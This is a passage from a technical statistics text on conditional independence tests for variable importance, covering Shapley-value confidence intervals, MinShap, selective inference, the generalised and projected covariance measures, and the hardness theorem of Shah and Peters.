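Van de Wiel and colleagues did not simulate the error rates of either test, but the calculation for conditional SHAP shows that neither is a valid test of conditional independence. In the running example, the outcome still depends on φ_2 given φ_1, so their null hypothesis is false for X2 and both tests will reject it with enough data. The tests can also reject the null hypothesis for a gene that is merely correlated with tumour stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues accept this because they want correlated variables to share the attribution, and they warn against interpreting the attributions causally without further assumptions.

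### Confidence intervals and the value zero

A Shapley value can also be defined as a property of the population and estimated with a confidence interval. In 2020, Brian Williamson and Jean Feng derived such intervals for Shapley shares of accuracy, refitting the model on randomly sampled subsets of the variables. In 2026, Justin Whitehouse and co-authors derived intervals for SHAP values aggregated over the population.

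A variable's share of accuracy is a weighted average of its LOCO importances within smaller sets of variables. When the share is positive, its estimate is approximately normal in large samples, and the confidence interval follows from the influence function. For X2 in the running example, the interval converges to 0.66 as the sample grows. This value correctly describes how much of the explained variance the Shapley rule gives to X2, but a share significantly above zero does not mean that X2 is needed for prediction.

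The confidence interval is not valid when the Shapley value is exactly zero. Because no gain can be negative, every gain must then be zero, and the estimate has the same degenerate null distribution as the LOCO estimate. The same repairs apply, with the same loss of power.

Averaged SHAP values have a related problem. Suppose that the estimated attribution is the true one plus an error e. Its square is

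(φ + e)² = φ² + 2 φ e + e²

If φ is zero everywhere, only e² is left, which is never negative. The mean absolute attribution becomes the mean of |e|, which is positive in every sample. An ordinary confidence interval around the mean of the estimated |φ| over test observations will therefore lie above zero even for a useless variable, if the test set is reasonably large.

Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, avoid the degenerate case by testing a whole function instead of one number. They study which variables determine how much a person benefits from a treatment. The Shapley value γ_j(x) of a variable is then a function of the person's characteristics, positive for some people and negative for others, and the null hypothesis is that it is zero for everybody. They replace γ_j by a smoothed version,

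γ̃_j(x) = E[K(x, X) γ_j(X)]

where the kernel K(x, x′) is a weight that is large when x and x′ are close. For suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian one on a bounded range, the smoothed function is zero everywhere only if γ_j is.

Smoothing averages γ_j without squaring it, so zero is no longer at the edge of the possible values. The first-order error need not vanish there, and the estimated function is approximately normal around the true one. The test statistic is n times the squared size of the estimated function, and a bootstrap approximates its null distribution. The theory allows machine learning estimates if certain products of their errors shrink faster than 1/√n. Because the kernel smooths out rapid changes, the test probably has little power against an effect that changes sign over short distances.

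The null hypothesis is still strict. For γ_j to be zero everywhere, X_j must add nothing to any subset of the other variables, so the hypothesis is false even for a redundant variable that can replace a useful one. Morzywołek and colleagues also list cases in which a variable matters but its Shapley value is small. With ten identical copies of a useful variable, for example, each copy gets a tenth of the credit. A variable that matters only in combination with all the others also gets little, because its effect appears with only one subset out of many. In both cases a test would need a large sample.

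### Randomisation tests for single terms

Jacopo Teneggi and co-authors linked Shapley values to the conditional randomisation test in 2023. Their test, SHAP-XRT, examines one term of the Shapley sum, v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), for one observation x and one fitted model f. The null hypothesis is that, once the variables in S are fixed at their observed values, fixing x_j as well does not change the distribution of the model's output. In both cases, the analyst draws the remaining variables from their conditional distribution given the fixed ones.

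In the simplest form of the test, the analyst draws one output A with x_S and x_j fixed and K outputs B_1, …, B_K with only x_S fixed. As in the original test, the p-value comes from the rank of A among these outputs and is exact if the analyst knows the conditional distributions.

Suppose f(x) = x1² and the observation is x1 = 2, x2 = 2. If S is empty, fixing x2 = 2 gives X1 a normal distribution with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19, which raises the average output from 1 to 3.43. The null hypothesis is therefore false for X2, but the simplest form of the test rejects it in only about 36% of runs because it relies on a single draw of A. If S contains X1, the output is always 4 and the null hypothesis is true. Whether the null hypothesis is true for X2 thus depends on S, and in both cases it concerns the model's output rather than Y.

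For classifiers, Teneggi and co-authors proved that the terms of the Shapley sum bound the expected p-values. One direction takes only a line. If f lies between 0 and 1, then A − B is at most 1 when A exceeds B, and at most 0 otherwise. Averaging gives

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ≤ P(A > B)

so with many draws the expected p-value is at most 1 minus the term. The guarantee is weak. A term of 0.3 is a large attribution for a predicted probability, but it only ensures an average p-value below 0.7. In the other direction, suppose that fixing x_j moves the output from exactly 0.500 to exactly 0.501. The term is 0.001, and the p-value is as small as K allows. The size of an attribution is a poor guide to its significance.

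A test of the whole attribution has to combine 2^(p−1) p-values, one for each subset. Twice their weighted average is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that all the terms are null, but that hypothesis is false for X2 too, because its term for the empty subset is not null.

### A minimum in place of the average

Most of these tests reject for X2 because a Shapley value gives a variable credit for any subset in which it helps. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, replace the average over subsets by the minimum:

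min over S of [V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S)]

Here V(S) is the accuracy of the best predictor that uses the variables in S, measured as the negative of its expected loss. For X1 in the running example, the gains are 2 and 0.69, so the minimum is 0.69. For X2, they are 1.31 and 0, so the minimum is 0. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, the Shapley shares are all positive, but the minima are 0 for X1 and X2 and 1 for X3, so only X3 still counts as important.

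The null hypothesis is meant to be equivalent to conditional independence. If X_j adds nothing to the set of all other variables, the minimum is zero, because that set is one of the subsets the minimum is taken over. The converse requires what Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, meaning that a variable that adds nothing to a subset also adds nothing to any larger subset.

They derive this from two assumptions about the causal graph. The outcome Y must not cause any of the variables, and the distribution must be faithful to the graph, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph's arrows imply it. The conclusion follows easily if the graph also contains every common cause. The variables that are still informative about Y given all the others are then its direct causes, and faithfulness makes a direct cause informative whatever other variables are known.

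Interactions can violate faithfulness. In the exclusive-or example, neither coin flip helps predict the outcome by itself, so the minimum is zero for both and MinShap discards both, whatever the sample size. The same happens for Y = X1 X2 + ε with independent standard normal variables. If X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.1, the minimum rises to only 0.02, compared with a LOCO importance of 0.99, so MinShap would need a very large sample to detect an interaction that LOCO would detect easily.

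A hidden common cause can produce the same failure without any interaction. Let H be an unmeasured signal with Y = H + ε, and let X2 = H + X1, so X1 is only noise in the measurement X2. If H and X1 are independent and standard normal, X1 alone explains none of the variance in Y, and X2 alone explains 0.5. Together they explain 1, because subtracting X1 from X2 recovers H. X1's minimum contribution is therefore zero, even though dropping it from the full model halves the explained variance.

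In practice the analyst draws K random orderings of the variables, adds the variables one at a time, refits the model at each step, and takes the smallest gain of X_j. The test rejects if this exceeds

√(−2 ln α) × se

with se the smallest standard error among the orderings. At α = 5% the factor is 2.45. A variant called Max-p computes a p-value for each ordering and rejects only if the largest is below the level. It relies on a normal approximation for each gain, which is doubtful here because a gain of exactly zero has the degenerate null distribution.

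The test can only work if at least one ordering places X_j after the variables that make it redundant. With s relevant variables, a random ordering does this with probability at least 1/(s + 1). For s = 8, the chance that every ordering fails to do this is at most 0.3% with K = 50 orderings, but can be as high as 15% with K = 16. The proof of validity does not cover this case, so the actual false rejection rate could exceed the level by up to that probability. Using more orderings reduces the risk but also reduces power, because a relevant variable has to pass more comparisons.

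Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with LOCO, the lasso and a test based on the covariance of residuals, using gradient boosting and 50 orderings, in four designs with 20 variables and 3,000 observations. MinShap was the most accurate overall and controlled false rejections, while LOCO selected too many irrelevant variables. MinShap's selections were also more stable. In the linear design with interactions, two repetitions shared 98% of the variables selected in either, compared with 71% for LOCO. The designs include interactions, but in three of the four, nearly all the interacting variables help to predict Y by themselves, because they are correlated with each other or have effects of their own. With small samples, LOCO did better than MinShap.

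The loss of power is clearer on real data. With random forests on data from 20,640 Californian housing districts, MinShap kept only latitude, longitude and median income. The mean squared error was 0.346, against 0.320 for the seven variables that LOCO selected, so at least one of the discarded variables must have been useful. With gradient boosting the difference was much smaller, at 0.328 against 0.326.

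### Testing the variables that came out on top

Analysts usually compute attributions for all the variables and then examine the highest-ranked ones, rather than testing a variable they chose in advance. If they test these variables on the same data, the p-values are too small, because the ranking tends to select variables whose attributions are inflated by noise.

If ten irrelevant variables have independent p-values, the smallest is below 5% with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the analyst keeps the two variables with the smallest p-values and tests one of them at random at the 5% level, the false rejection rate is about 24%.

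Selecting variables on one part of the data and testing them on the rest removes this bias but reduces the sample for both. Selective inference uses all the data for both steps and instead changes the null distribution. It compares the statistic only with the values it could have taken in samples that would have led to the same selection. Suppose that an analyst has two independent statistics, each standard normal under its null hypothesis, and tests whichever is larger in absolute value. If they are 2.1 and 1.5, the usual p-value of the winner is P(|Z| > 2.1), about 0.036. But the winner had to exceed 1.5 to be tested at all, so the corrected p-value is

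P(|Z| > 2.1) / P(|Z| > 1.5) = 0.036 / 0.134 ≈ 0.27

If the other statistic had been 0.3, the corrected p-value would have been about 0.047. The closer the two statistics are, the more the correction raises the p-value.

Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, extend this to Shapley values. They fit regressions on radial basis functions (fixed bell-shaped curves) with a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation. A variable's score is its Shapley-weighted reduction in the penalised training loss over all subsets of the other variables. The analyst keeps the k variables with the highest scores and tests one of them.

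The null hypothesis is that the variable would not reduce the loss for any subset of the selected variables if the outcomes contained no noise. They show that this is equivalent to

P μ = 0

where μ is the vector of true expected outcomes and P projects it onto a space of d dimensions that depends on the variable. The statistic is the length of the projected outcomes, R = ‖P Y‖ / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a variable chosen in advance, R follows a chi distribution with d degrees of freedom, the distribution of the length of a vector of d independent standard normal numbers.

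To correct for the selection, they hold fixed the part of Y outside this space and the direction of the part inside it. Only the length r can then vary:

y(r) = z + σ r u

where z is the fixed part and u the fixed direction. The scores and the cross-validation errors are all quadratic functions of the outcomes. The condition that one variable outranks another, or that one penalty beats another, is therefore a quadratic inequality in r. Solving all the inequalities gives the intervals of r for which the analyst would have selected the same variables and the same penalty. The null distribution is the chi distribution truncated to these intervals, and the p-value is the share of its mass at or beyond the observed length.

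The level is exact at any sample size, but only under strong assumptions. The test treats the values of the variables as fixed, so its conclusion applies to these observations, not new ones. It also assumes independent normal noise with a known variance. The analyst must choose the basis functions without looking at Y, and the choice of which selected variable to test may depend only on which variables were selected. Testing the top-scoring variable requires a further correction. The guarantee covers a single test and does not extend to a list of discoveries. The method also enumerates every subset, which for 30 variables means more than 500 million subsets per variable.

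They simulated ten variables with 20, 40 or 60 observations, kept the top two and tested one at random, with 10,000 data sets per setting. When the outcome was pure noise, the corrected test rejected in 4.6% to 5.2% of data sets. The uncorrected test rejected in 14% to 26%, in line with the rough calculation above. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplied each p-value by 1,530 to cover every possible selection, rejected in at most 0.04%. None of these settings contained a relevant variable, so the simulations don't measure the false rejection rate for an irrelevant variable selected alongside a relevant one.

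When one variable affected the outcome, the corrected test had more power than Bonferroni with 20 or 40 observations. With 60 observations and the strongest signal, Bonferroni was slightly better, probably because the truncation can discard strong evidence. For example, suppose d = 1 and the analyst would have chosen the same penalty only for r between 3.0 and 3.6. An observed r of 3.1 then has an uncorrected p-value of 0.002 and a corrected one of about 0.68.

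On eight public data sets with 60 observations each, the corrected test rejected in 26% to 98% of subsamples. Shida and colleagues interpret these rates as power, assuming the selected variables are relevant. They scaled the outcome to unit variance and set σ to 1. This overstates the noise if the variables explain any of the outcome, which makes the test conservative.

When two variables are correlated, a rejection can show that at least one of them matters without showing which. Shida and colleagues work out the case of two selected variables with one basis function each. Unless the two columns are orthogonal, the projection P is the same for both variables, so they share a null hypothesis and get identical p-values, even if their Shapley scores are far apart.

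## Why a test valid for every distribution has no power

The exact tests described so far each rest on an assumption. The conditional randomisation test requires the distribution of the variables to be known, and the selective test of Shida and colleagues requires normal noise with a known variance. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that a test of conditional independence that is valid without any such assumption has no power.

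### The theorem

Suppose that X_j, X_-j and Y have a joint density, so that X_-j is continuous. If a test, randomized or not, rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution for which conditional independence is true, then it also rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution for which conditional independence is false. This holds for every sample size n and every level α.

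A test that holds its 5% level for every distribution has no more power than rejecting at random 5% of the time. In the running example, such a test would reject for X1 in at most 5% of samples, even with a million observations. Lundborg and colleagues point out that testing conditional mean independence has the same problem, because any valid test of it is also a valid test of conditional independence.

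The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some test holds its level everywhere and yet rejects for X1 in the running example 60% of the time. One can then build a distribution in which the null hypothesis is true and the test still rejects about 60% of the time:

1. Round each value of X1 to a fixed number of decimals, say from 1.3702… to 1.37.
2. Cut off the matching value of X2 after 29 decimals and write the digits of the rounded X1 behind it. The new X2 differs from the old one only from the thirtieth decimal on.
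3. Add independent noise to both columns beyond the last digits used, so that they are continuous again. Leave Y as it was.
4. In the new distribution X2 contains the rounded X1, and the remaining decimals of X1 are pure noise. X1 therefore tells nothing about Y once X2 is known, and the null hypothesis is true.
5. With fine enough rounding, every new observation is almost identical to the old one, so the test almost always reaches the same decision. Its false rejection rate is about 60%, which contradicts the assumption.

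A test could inspect the thirtieth decimal of X2, and step 5 would fail for that test. Shah and Peters therefore consider a huge number of hiding places that hardly overlap, and show that for any given test at least one of them works.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a version without rounding. Let C be standard normal, let D be its thirtieth decimal digit, and let A and B each equal D plus independent standard normal noise. A and B have a correlation of about 0.89, and C seems unrelated to both. Yet A and B are independent given C, because C determines D. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it would not store the digit that explains the correlation.

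A test of a mean that is valid for every distribution also has no power, but for a different reason. Replacing one observation in a million with a value near −1,000,000 changes a distribution's mean from 1 to 0, yet a sample of 100 will almost never include that value. Every distribution with a nonzero mean is therefore practically identical to some distribution in the null hypothesis. Shah and Peters show that this is not so for conditional independence, because some dependent distributions differ from every null distribution by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. An analyst who knew the hiding place could tell such a null distribution from the dependent one, but without that knowledge the analyst faces an average over all the hiding places, which looks just like the dependent distribution. Bounding the data rules out extreme values and makes useful tests of a mean possible,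 but the theorem holds for bounded variables too.

Hidden digits are a mathematical device, and nobody expects them in real data. A milder version of the problem needs only a regression function that is hard to learn. Shah and Peters simulated a single conditioning variable Z and two variables that both equal the wave

exp(−Z²/2) sin(aZ)

plus independent noise, so that they are independent given Z. For each of the sample sizes 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they found a frequency a at which their own test rejected more than 5% of the time. If the regression misses the wave completely, the two variables keep a correlation of about 0.22 after adjustment, and a 5% test rejects in about 60% of samples of 100 observations.

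### Why shuffling works for ordinary independence

No such theorem holds for ordinary independence. If X_j and Y are independent, shuffling X_j across observations leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the rank of the real score among the shuffled ones gives an exact p-value whatever the distribution. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that some tests of ordinary independence hold their level at every sample size and, with probability 1, make only finitely many mistakes as the data accumulate.

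Under conditional independence, the analyst can shuffle values of X_j only among observations with the same X_-j. If X_-j is continuous, no two observations share a value, so no shuffle is possible. If X_-j is discrete, such as sex or blood group, the analyst can shuffle within each group, and Sutherland proves that the same strong guarantee then holds. The test has power only if the groups are large enough. Twenty binary variables define about a million groups, so in a sample of a few thousand most observations would be alone in their group. The test would still be valid, but it would have almost no power.

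Only X_-j has to be continuous for the theorem to apply, so the theorem also covers a binary Y. In that case, the null hypothesis is that X_j has the same distribution in the two groups of people defined by Y, given the other variables.

### A weaker guarantee

The theorem excludes tests that hold their level at every sample size. It also excludes tests that hold it uniformly in the limit, meaning that beyond some sample size the false rejection rate is close to 5% for all null distributions at once. Most practical tests have only a pointwise guarantee. The rate approaches 5% for each null distribution, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. The t-test has this weaker guarantee, and with enough data it detects any nonzero mean.

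For years it was unknown whether a test of conditional independence could do the same. Two arguments that it could, published in 2011 and 2012, contained errors. Sutherland has now shown that it cannot. For every test with a pointwise level of 5% and every margin, however small, there is a dependent distribution for which the test's power in large samples is at most 5% plus that margin. This is true even when the dependent distributions must have smooth densities.

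Some power is possible under the pointwise guarantee, though, and Sutherland constructs a test that has it. Let Δ be a measure of conditional dependence between 0 and 1 that is zero exactly when conditional independence is true, and let Δ̂ be an estimate that approaches Δ as the data grow. The test rejects with probability

α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ̂/δ)

where the analyst chooses δ. With α = 5% and δ = 0.1, its rejection rate in large samples is 5% when Δ = 0, about 52% when Δ = 0.05, and 100% when Δ is 0.1 or more. If the analyst lets δ shrink as the sample grows, the power goes to 1 for every dependent distribution. But then there is a null distribution for which the false rejection rate keeps coming back close to 100%, at larger and larger sample sizes.

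*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) reports that Waudby-Smith and co-authors have extended the impossibility result to tests that let the analyst keep collecting data and stop at any time.

### Ways to shrink the null hypothesis

A usable test must therefore give up validity for some null distributions, and what distinguishes the available tests is which ones they give up.

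The model-X assumption allows only distributions in which X_j has a known distribution given X_-j. In the running example, an analyst who knows how X1 varies given X2 also knows that the decimals of X2 do not contain X1.

A second group of tests requires good estimates of the regressions of X_j on X_-j and of Y on X_-j. These tests are not guaranteed to be valid for distributions in which the regression method cannot learn how X_j or Y depends on the other variables, such as the fast wave above.

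Smoothness assumptions limit how quickly the distributions of X_j and Y change as X_-j changes, so observations with similar X_-j are almost exchangeable and the analyst can shuffle among them. In the method Kim and co-authors introduced in 2022, the analyst sorts the observations into bins by X_-j, without looking at X_j or Y, and shuffles X_j within each bin. Small bins make the shuffled values more realistic but leave fewer ways to shuffle. Kim and co-authors used about n^(2/5) bins, or 16 for 1,000 observations. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, prove that bins of only two observations reduce power by at most a constant factor when the distributions are smooth. When 100 observations from the running example are sorted by X1, neighbours near the centre differ by about 0.025, which is close enough. With ten independent conditioning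 variables instead of one, the nearest of 100 observations is typically more than two standard deviations away, so smoothness is a much stronger assumption.

*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) replaces the smoothness assumption with a constraint on the shape of the distribution of X_j given X_-j, such as that X_j tends to increase with X_-j. This avoids estimating a distribution or tuning, but the analyst needs a reason to believe the constraint holds. The linear model behind the t-test is also a severe restriction.

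Some tests avoid the theorem by changing the question, as AICO does by testing a hypothesis about one fitted model.

### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters chose the second restriction because analysts already know how to judge whether a regression predicts well. Their test, the generalised covariance measure (GCM), starts by splitting X_j and Y into a part that the other variables predict and a remainder:

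X_j = ν(X_-j) + ξ and Y = m_-j(X_-j) + e

Here ν and m_-j are the expected values of X_j and Y given X_-j. If X_j and Y are conditionally independent, ξ and e are independent with mean zero at every value of X_-j, so the expected value of ξe is zero. The analyst estimates both regressions with any method, computes the products of the residuals

R_i = (x_ij − ν̂(x_i,-j)) × (y_i − m̂_-j(x_i,-j))

and divides their average by its standard error:

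T = √n × mean(R) / sd(R)

Under the null hypothesis T is approximately standard normal, and a two-sided 5% test rejects when it lies beyond ±1.96.

With linear regressions, T is almost the classical test of a partial correlation, but the GCM divides by the standard deviation of the products of residuals, while the classical test divides by the product of the two residual standard deviations. Shah and Peters illustrate this with X = Z N and Y = Z N′, where Z, N and N′ are independent and standard normal. X and Y are independent given Z, but both vary more when Z is far from zero. The product XY has variance 3, while the classical formula uses 1, so the classical test rejects in about 26% of large samples and the GCM in 5%.

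The two estimated regressions are never exact. Write a_i for the error of ν̂ and b_i for the error of m̂_-j at observation i. Then

R_i = (ξ_i + a_i)(e_i + b_i) = ξ_i e_i + ξ_i b_i + e_i a_i + a_i b_i

The first term gives the normal distribution. The two middle terms average out, because each multiplies an estimation error by noise with mean zero. Only a_i b_i can shift the statistic systematically. After multiplication by √n, its average is at most

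√(n × mean(a²) × mean(b²))

so the shift vanishes if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This is the main condition for the test to be valid in large samples.

Neither regression has to be very accurate. With 10,000 observations and unit noise, mean squared errors of 0.001 in both regressions shift T by at most 0.1, and the false rejection rate stays at about 5%. With errors of 0.01, the shift can reach 1 and the false rejection rate 17%. An accurate estimate of one function makes up for a poor estimate of the other, so this condition is easier to meet than a condition on a single regression. Conditional permutation importance has a similar double robustness, but the GCM also has a known null distribution. Unlike the loss differences in LOCO, the products ξe do not vanish when the variable is irrelevant, so the normal approximation still holds in that case.

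Sample splitting is optional for the GCM. Neither regression uses X_j and Y together, so under the null hypothesis ξ still has mean zero given Y and X_-j, even if m̂_-j has fitted some of the noise in Y. Shah and Peters recommend using all the data both to fit the regressions and to compute the test statistic, because regression errors are usually smaller on the training data.

In their simulations, with 50 to 400 observations and boosted trees, the GCM held its level once the sample was large enough to learn the regressions. More recently, He et al. studied samples too small for this. They traced the false rejections of a kernel-based test, of which the GCM is nearly a special case, to regression errors. In one simulation, the test rejected true null hypotheses in 21% of samples at a nominal 5% level. The errors of the two regressions are smooth functions of the same variables and tend to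 be correlated, so splitting the sample does not remove them.

### A zero covariance for a variable that matters

For X1 in the running example, the GCM fails even if both regressions are perfect. Given X2 = x2, X1 equals 0.9 x2 + ξ, where ξ has variance 0.19. Squaring gives

Y = 0.81 x2² + 1.8 x2 ξ + ξ² + ε

The covariance of ξ with the first term is zero, because x2 is fixed. Its covariance with ξ² is zero because the normal distribution is symmetric. What remains is

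Cov(X1, Y | X2 = x2) = 1.8 × 0.19 × x2 = 0.342 x2

This has the same sign as x2, and its average is zero. The GCM therefore rejects for X1 in about 5% of large samples, as it does for X2 and as the robust t-test did. Flexible regressions help the test hold its level, but its last step is still linear in X_j.

In 2022, Scheidegger and co-authors proposed a weighted version that multiplies each R_i by a function of X_-j. With a weight of +1 when x2 is positive and −1 when it is negative, the covariances no longer cancel. Their weighted average is 0.27, and about 60 observations give 80% power. The analyst has to learn the weight from separate data, and He and colleagues found that choosing weights for power can raise the false rejection rate, because the weights may fit the regression errors.

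If X1 and X2 are independent, the conditional covariance is zero at every value of x2, so no weight helps. Shah and Peters suggest running the GCM on several transformations of X_j and taking the largest statistic. The transformation X1² would work here, but the analyst would have to think of it in advance, the same difficulty that made linear regression unsuitable.

### Learning the direction on half the data

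The projected covariance measure (PCM) of Lundborg and colleagues, a test of conditional mean independence, learns the transformation from the data. If Y is conditionally mean independent of X_j, the remainder e = Y − m_-j(X_-j) is uncorrelated with every function of the variables. If it is not, some function is correlated with e, and the best one for the test is

[m(X) − m_-j(X_-j)] / Var(Y | X)

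where m is the best predictor that uses all the variables. The numerator is what X_j adds to the prediction, and the division gives less weight to observations with noisy outcomes. The test has four steps:

1. On one half of the data, train a model of Y on all the variables.
2. Regress its predictions on X_-j and subtract the result, which leaves an estimate of what X_j adds. Divide by an estimate of the noise variance if desired. Call the resulting function the direction.
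3. On the other half, regress Y on X_-j, and regress the direction on X_-j.
4. Multiply the two sets of residuals, compute T as in the GCM, and reject at the 5% level if T exceeds 1.645.

The test is one-sided because the direction already includes the sign of the effect. For X1 in the running example, the ideal direction without the division is x1² − 0.81 x2² − 0.19. Its expected product with e is τ, which is 0.69 here. If the direction estimated from the first half of the data matches this one exactly, about 66 observations in the second half give 80% power.

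| Relation between X1, X2 and Y | Cov(X1, Y given X2 = x2) | GCM | Weighted GCM | PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X1 + ε, correlation 0.9 | 0.19 | detects X1 | detects X1 | detects X1 |
| Y = X1² + ε, correlation 0.9 | 0.342 x2 | no power | detects X1 | detects X1 |
| Y = X1² + ε, independent variables | 0 | no power | no power | detects X1 |

Under the null hypothesis the true direction is zero, so the estimated one is pure noise that shrinks as the data grow. This looks like the problem that spoiled the normal approximation for LOCO, but here the noise cancels. Take Y = βX + ε with β = 0, and let b be the slope estimated on the first half. The estimated direction is b x, and the product for a test observation is roughly

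b × x × ε

The factor b appears in both the mean and the standard deviation of the products, so it drops out of T except for its sign. That sign comes from the other half of the data, and a standard normal variable multiplied by an independent random sign is still standard normal. In the LOCO difference, 2 b x ε − b² x², b does not cancel in this way because of the second term.

For flexible models, Lundborg and colleagues prove that T is standard normal in large samples under a condition like the one for the GCM. The product of the errors of the two regressions in step 3 must shrink faster than 1/n, with the error for the direction measured relative to the size of its residuals. The result holds uniformly over the null distributions that satisfy the conditions. A poor direction reduces power but does not affect validity, and the power still approaches 1 if the direction is positively correlated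 with the true one.

In a linear model, the PCM detects effects for which τ is of order 1/n, the same order as for the t-test. If the regression functions have s derivatives and there are d variables in all, the smallest detectable τ is of order

n^(−4s/(4s+d))

for a version of the test that uses spline regressions and extra sample splits, provided s is at least 3d/4. Lundborg and colleagues also prove that no test can improve on this order for all such functions. With eight variables and six derivatives the exponent is −0.75, so halving the detectable τ takes about 2.5 times as much data, compared with twice as much in a linear model.

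Two analysts can split the same data differently and get different answers. The recommended version therefore averages T over several random splits and keeps the threshold of 1.645. An average varies less than a single statistic, so this version usually rejects less than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis.

The simulations, published in 2024, used seven conditioning variables and 2,500 repetitions per setting. In the first null setting, X_j and Y both followed a sine wave in one conditioning variable. The kernel-based test and the standard p-value of an additive model rejected so often that Lundborg and colleagues left both out of the power comparison. In larger samples, the PCM with a single split rejected close to 5% of the time, and the averaged version rejected less often. With random forests, 10,000 to 40,000 observations and noise that depended on X_j, the averaged PCM again held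 its level, while the GCM and its weighted versions rejected too often.

They measured power in three settings. In one, the conditional covariance averaged to zero, as it does for X1 in the running example. In another it was zero everywhere, and in the third X_j mattered only through an interaction. With random forests, only the PCM had good power in all three. With additive models, it had little power in the third setting, and only in larger samples, because the direction comes from the model that the analyst trains in step 1 and an additive model cannot represent an interaction.

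Later tests of the same null hypothesis search for signal in e in different ways. *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (2025) compares the remainder with a dense family of functions instead of one learned direction. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) needs only the regression of Y on X_-j. It joins pairs of held-out observations in a graph, sums the products of their residuals over the joined pairs, and compares the standardised sum with a normal distribution. Because the regression's error is not multiplied by a second regression's error, as it is in the GCM, an inaccurate fit probably does more harm here.

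### The best power under the model-X assumption

Under the model-X assumption, a test can be valid without further assumptions, so the open question is how much power it can have. *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X* (Katsevich and Ramdas, 2021) derives the most powerful test against any given alternative.

They first show that a valid test under model-X must hold its level for each fixed set of values of Y and X_-j. Once those values are fixed, the null hypothesis leaves only one distribution for the column of X_j, the known one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem, states that the most powerful test of one distribution against another rejects when the ratio of their densities is large. By Bayes' rule, that ratio for a single observation is

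p(x_j | y, x_-j) / p(x_j | x_-j) = p(y | x_j, x_-j) / p(y | x_-j)

The denominator on the right does not involve x_j, so it is the same for the real column and for every redrawn one. The most powerful test is therefore the conditional randomisation test whose score is the probability of the observed outcomes under the true model of Y. If the noise is normal with constant variance, this score is equivalent to the sum of squared errors of the true regression function, and a low sum is evidence against the null hypothesis. For X1 in the running example, the analyst would compute the sum of (y_i − x_i1²)² on the real data and on the redrawn data.

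Analysts don't know the true model, so they use a trained one instead. The result supports using scores based on a model's loss rather than its coefficients, although Katsevich and Ramdas did not compare the two in practice.

They also weaken the assumption, so that the analyst needs to know only the mean and the variance of X_j given X_-j. The GCM with the known mean in place of ν̂ then holds its level in large samples, however poor the estimate of m_-j, because the error a_i is zero and so is the product a_i b_i. The test needs no redrawing, and in large samples it almost always reaches the same decision as the conditional randomisation test with the same score. In their simulations with a binary X_j and up to 500 other variables, the normal approximation was already good at 100 observations.

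An inaccurate regression of Y still costs power, and for a linear effect the cost has a simple formula. Suppose that

Y = β (X_j − ν(X_-j)) + g(X_-j) + ε

with noise variance σ², and that the estimate of g has mean squared error E². If the variance of X_j given X_-j is a constant s², the test statistic is approximately normal with variance 1 and mean

√n × β × s / √(σ² + E²)

The prediction error acts as extra noise. With β = 0.2, σ = 1, 100 observations and a correlation of 0.9 between X_j and one other variable, s² is 0.19. A perfect estimate of g then gives a mean of 0.87 and power of about 14%, the same as for the t-test in linear regression. If the prediction error is as large as the noise, the mean falls to 0.62 and power to about 9%, and making up for the loss takes twice as much data. The formula assumes a linear effect of X_j. This score has no power for X1 in the running example,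 because it is the same as the GCM.

Wang and Janson (2020), in *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs*, compare scores when the number of variables p is a fixed fraction κ of n and Y is linear in all of them. With the least-squares coefficient as the score, the mean of the statistic is √(1 − κ) times what it would be with only a few variables. With 250 variables and 500 observations, that factor is 0.71. The plain covariance of X_j and Y avoids this loss but treats the effects of all the other variables as noise. It is the better score only if those variables explain less than a fraction κ (half, in this example) of the variance left over by X_j. A score that first removes the other variables' effects with a well-tuned lasso is at least as powerful as both. For independent normal variables, Wang and Janson also prove that selecting variables with p-values from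 the conditional randomisation test is more powerful than using knockoffs.

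## Measured error rates and power

The theorems in the earlier sections assume large samples, accurate regressions or a known distribution. Simulations can show what happens when these assumptions fail, because the researcher decides which variables matter and can count the false rejections. In many published comparisons, the people who designed the simulations also invented one of the tests being compared.

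### A test that gained power from extra trees

Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler, who wrote the original random forest software, suggested a simple test for permutation importance. The analyst computes the importance separately for each of the B trees in the forest, and the test statistic is

z = mean importance / (s / √B)

where s is the standard deviation of the importance across trees. The test rejects when z exceeds a threshold from the normal distribution.

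In *Danger*, Strobl and Zeileis (2008) simulated a yes-or-no outcome and five variables, only one of which mattered. They used 100, 200 or 500 observations and 100, 200 or 500 trees, with 1,000 repetitions per setting. Power rose with the strength of the effect, as it should, but also with the number of trees, which the analyst can set to any value. Power fell to zero when the sample was large compared with the number of trees, so collecting more data made the test worse.

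The formula explains the effect of the number of trees. Suppose the mean importance is 0.02 and s is 0.2. With 100 trees z is 1, and with 500 trees it is 2.24, which is significant at the 5% level even though no observations were added. Growing more trees on the same data measures the importance in that data set more precisely, but adds no evidence about the population. With enough trees, even an irrelevant variable becomes significant whenever its importance in the data set happens to be above zero, which probably occurs in about half of all samples. Power fell as the sample size grew because the standard error increased faster than the mean importance did.

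### Why LOCO needs more observations than the GCM

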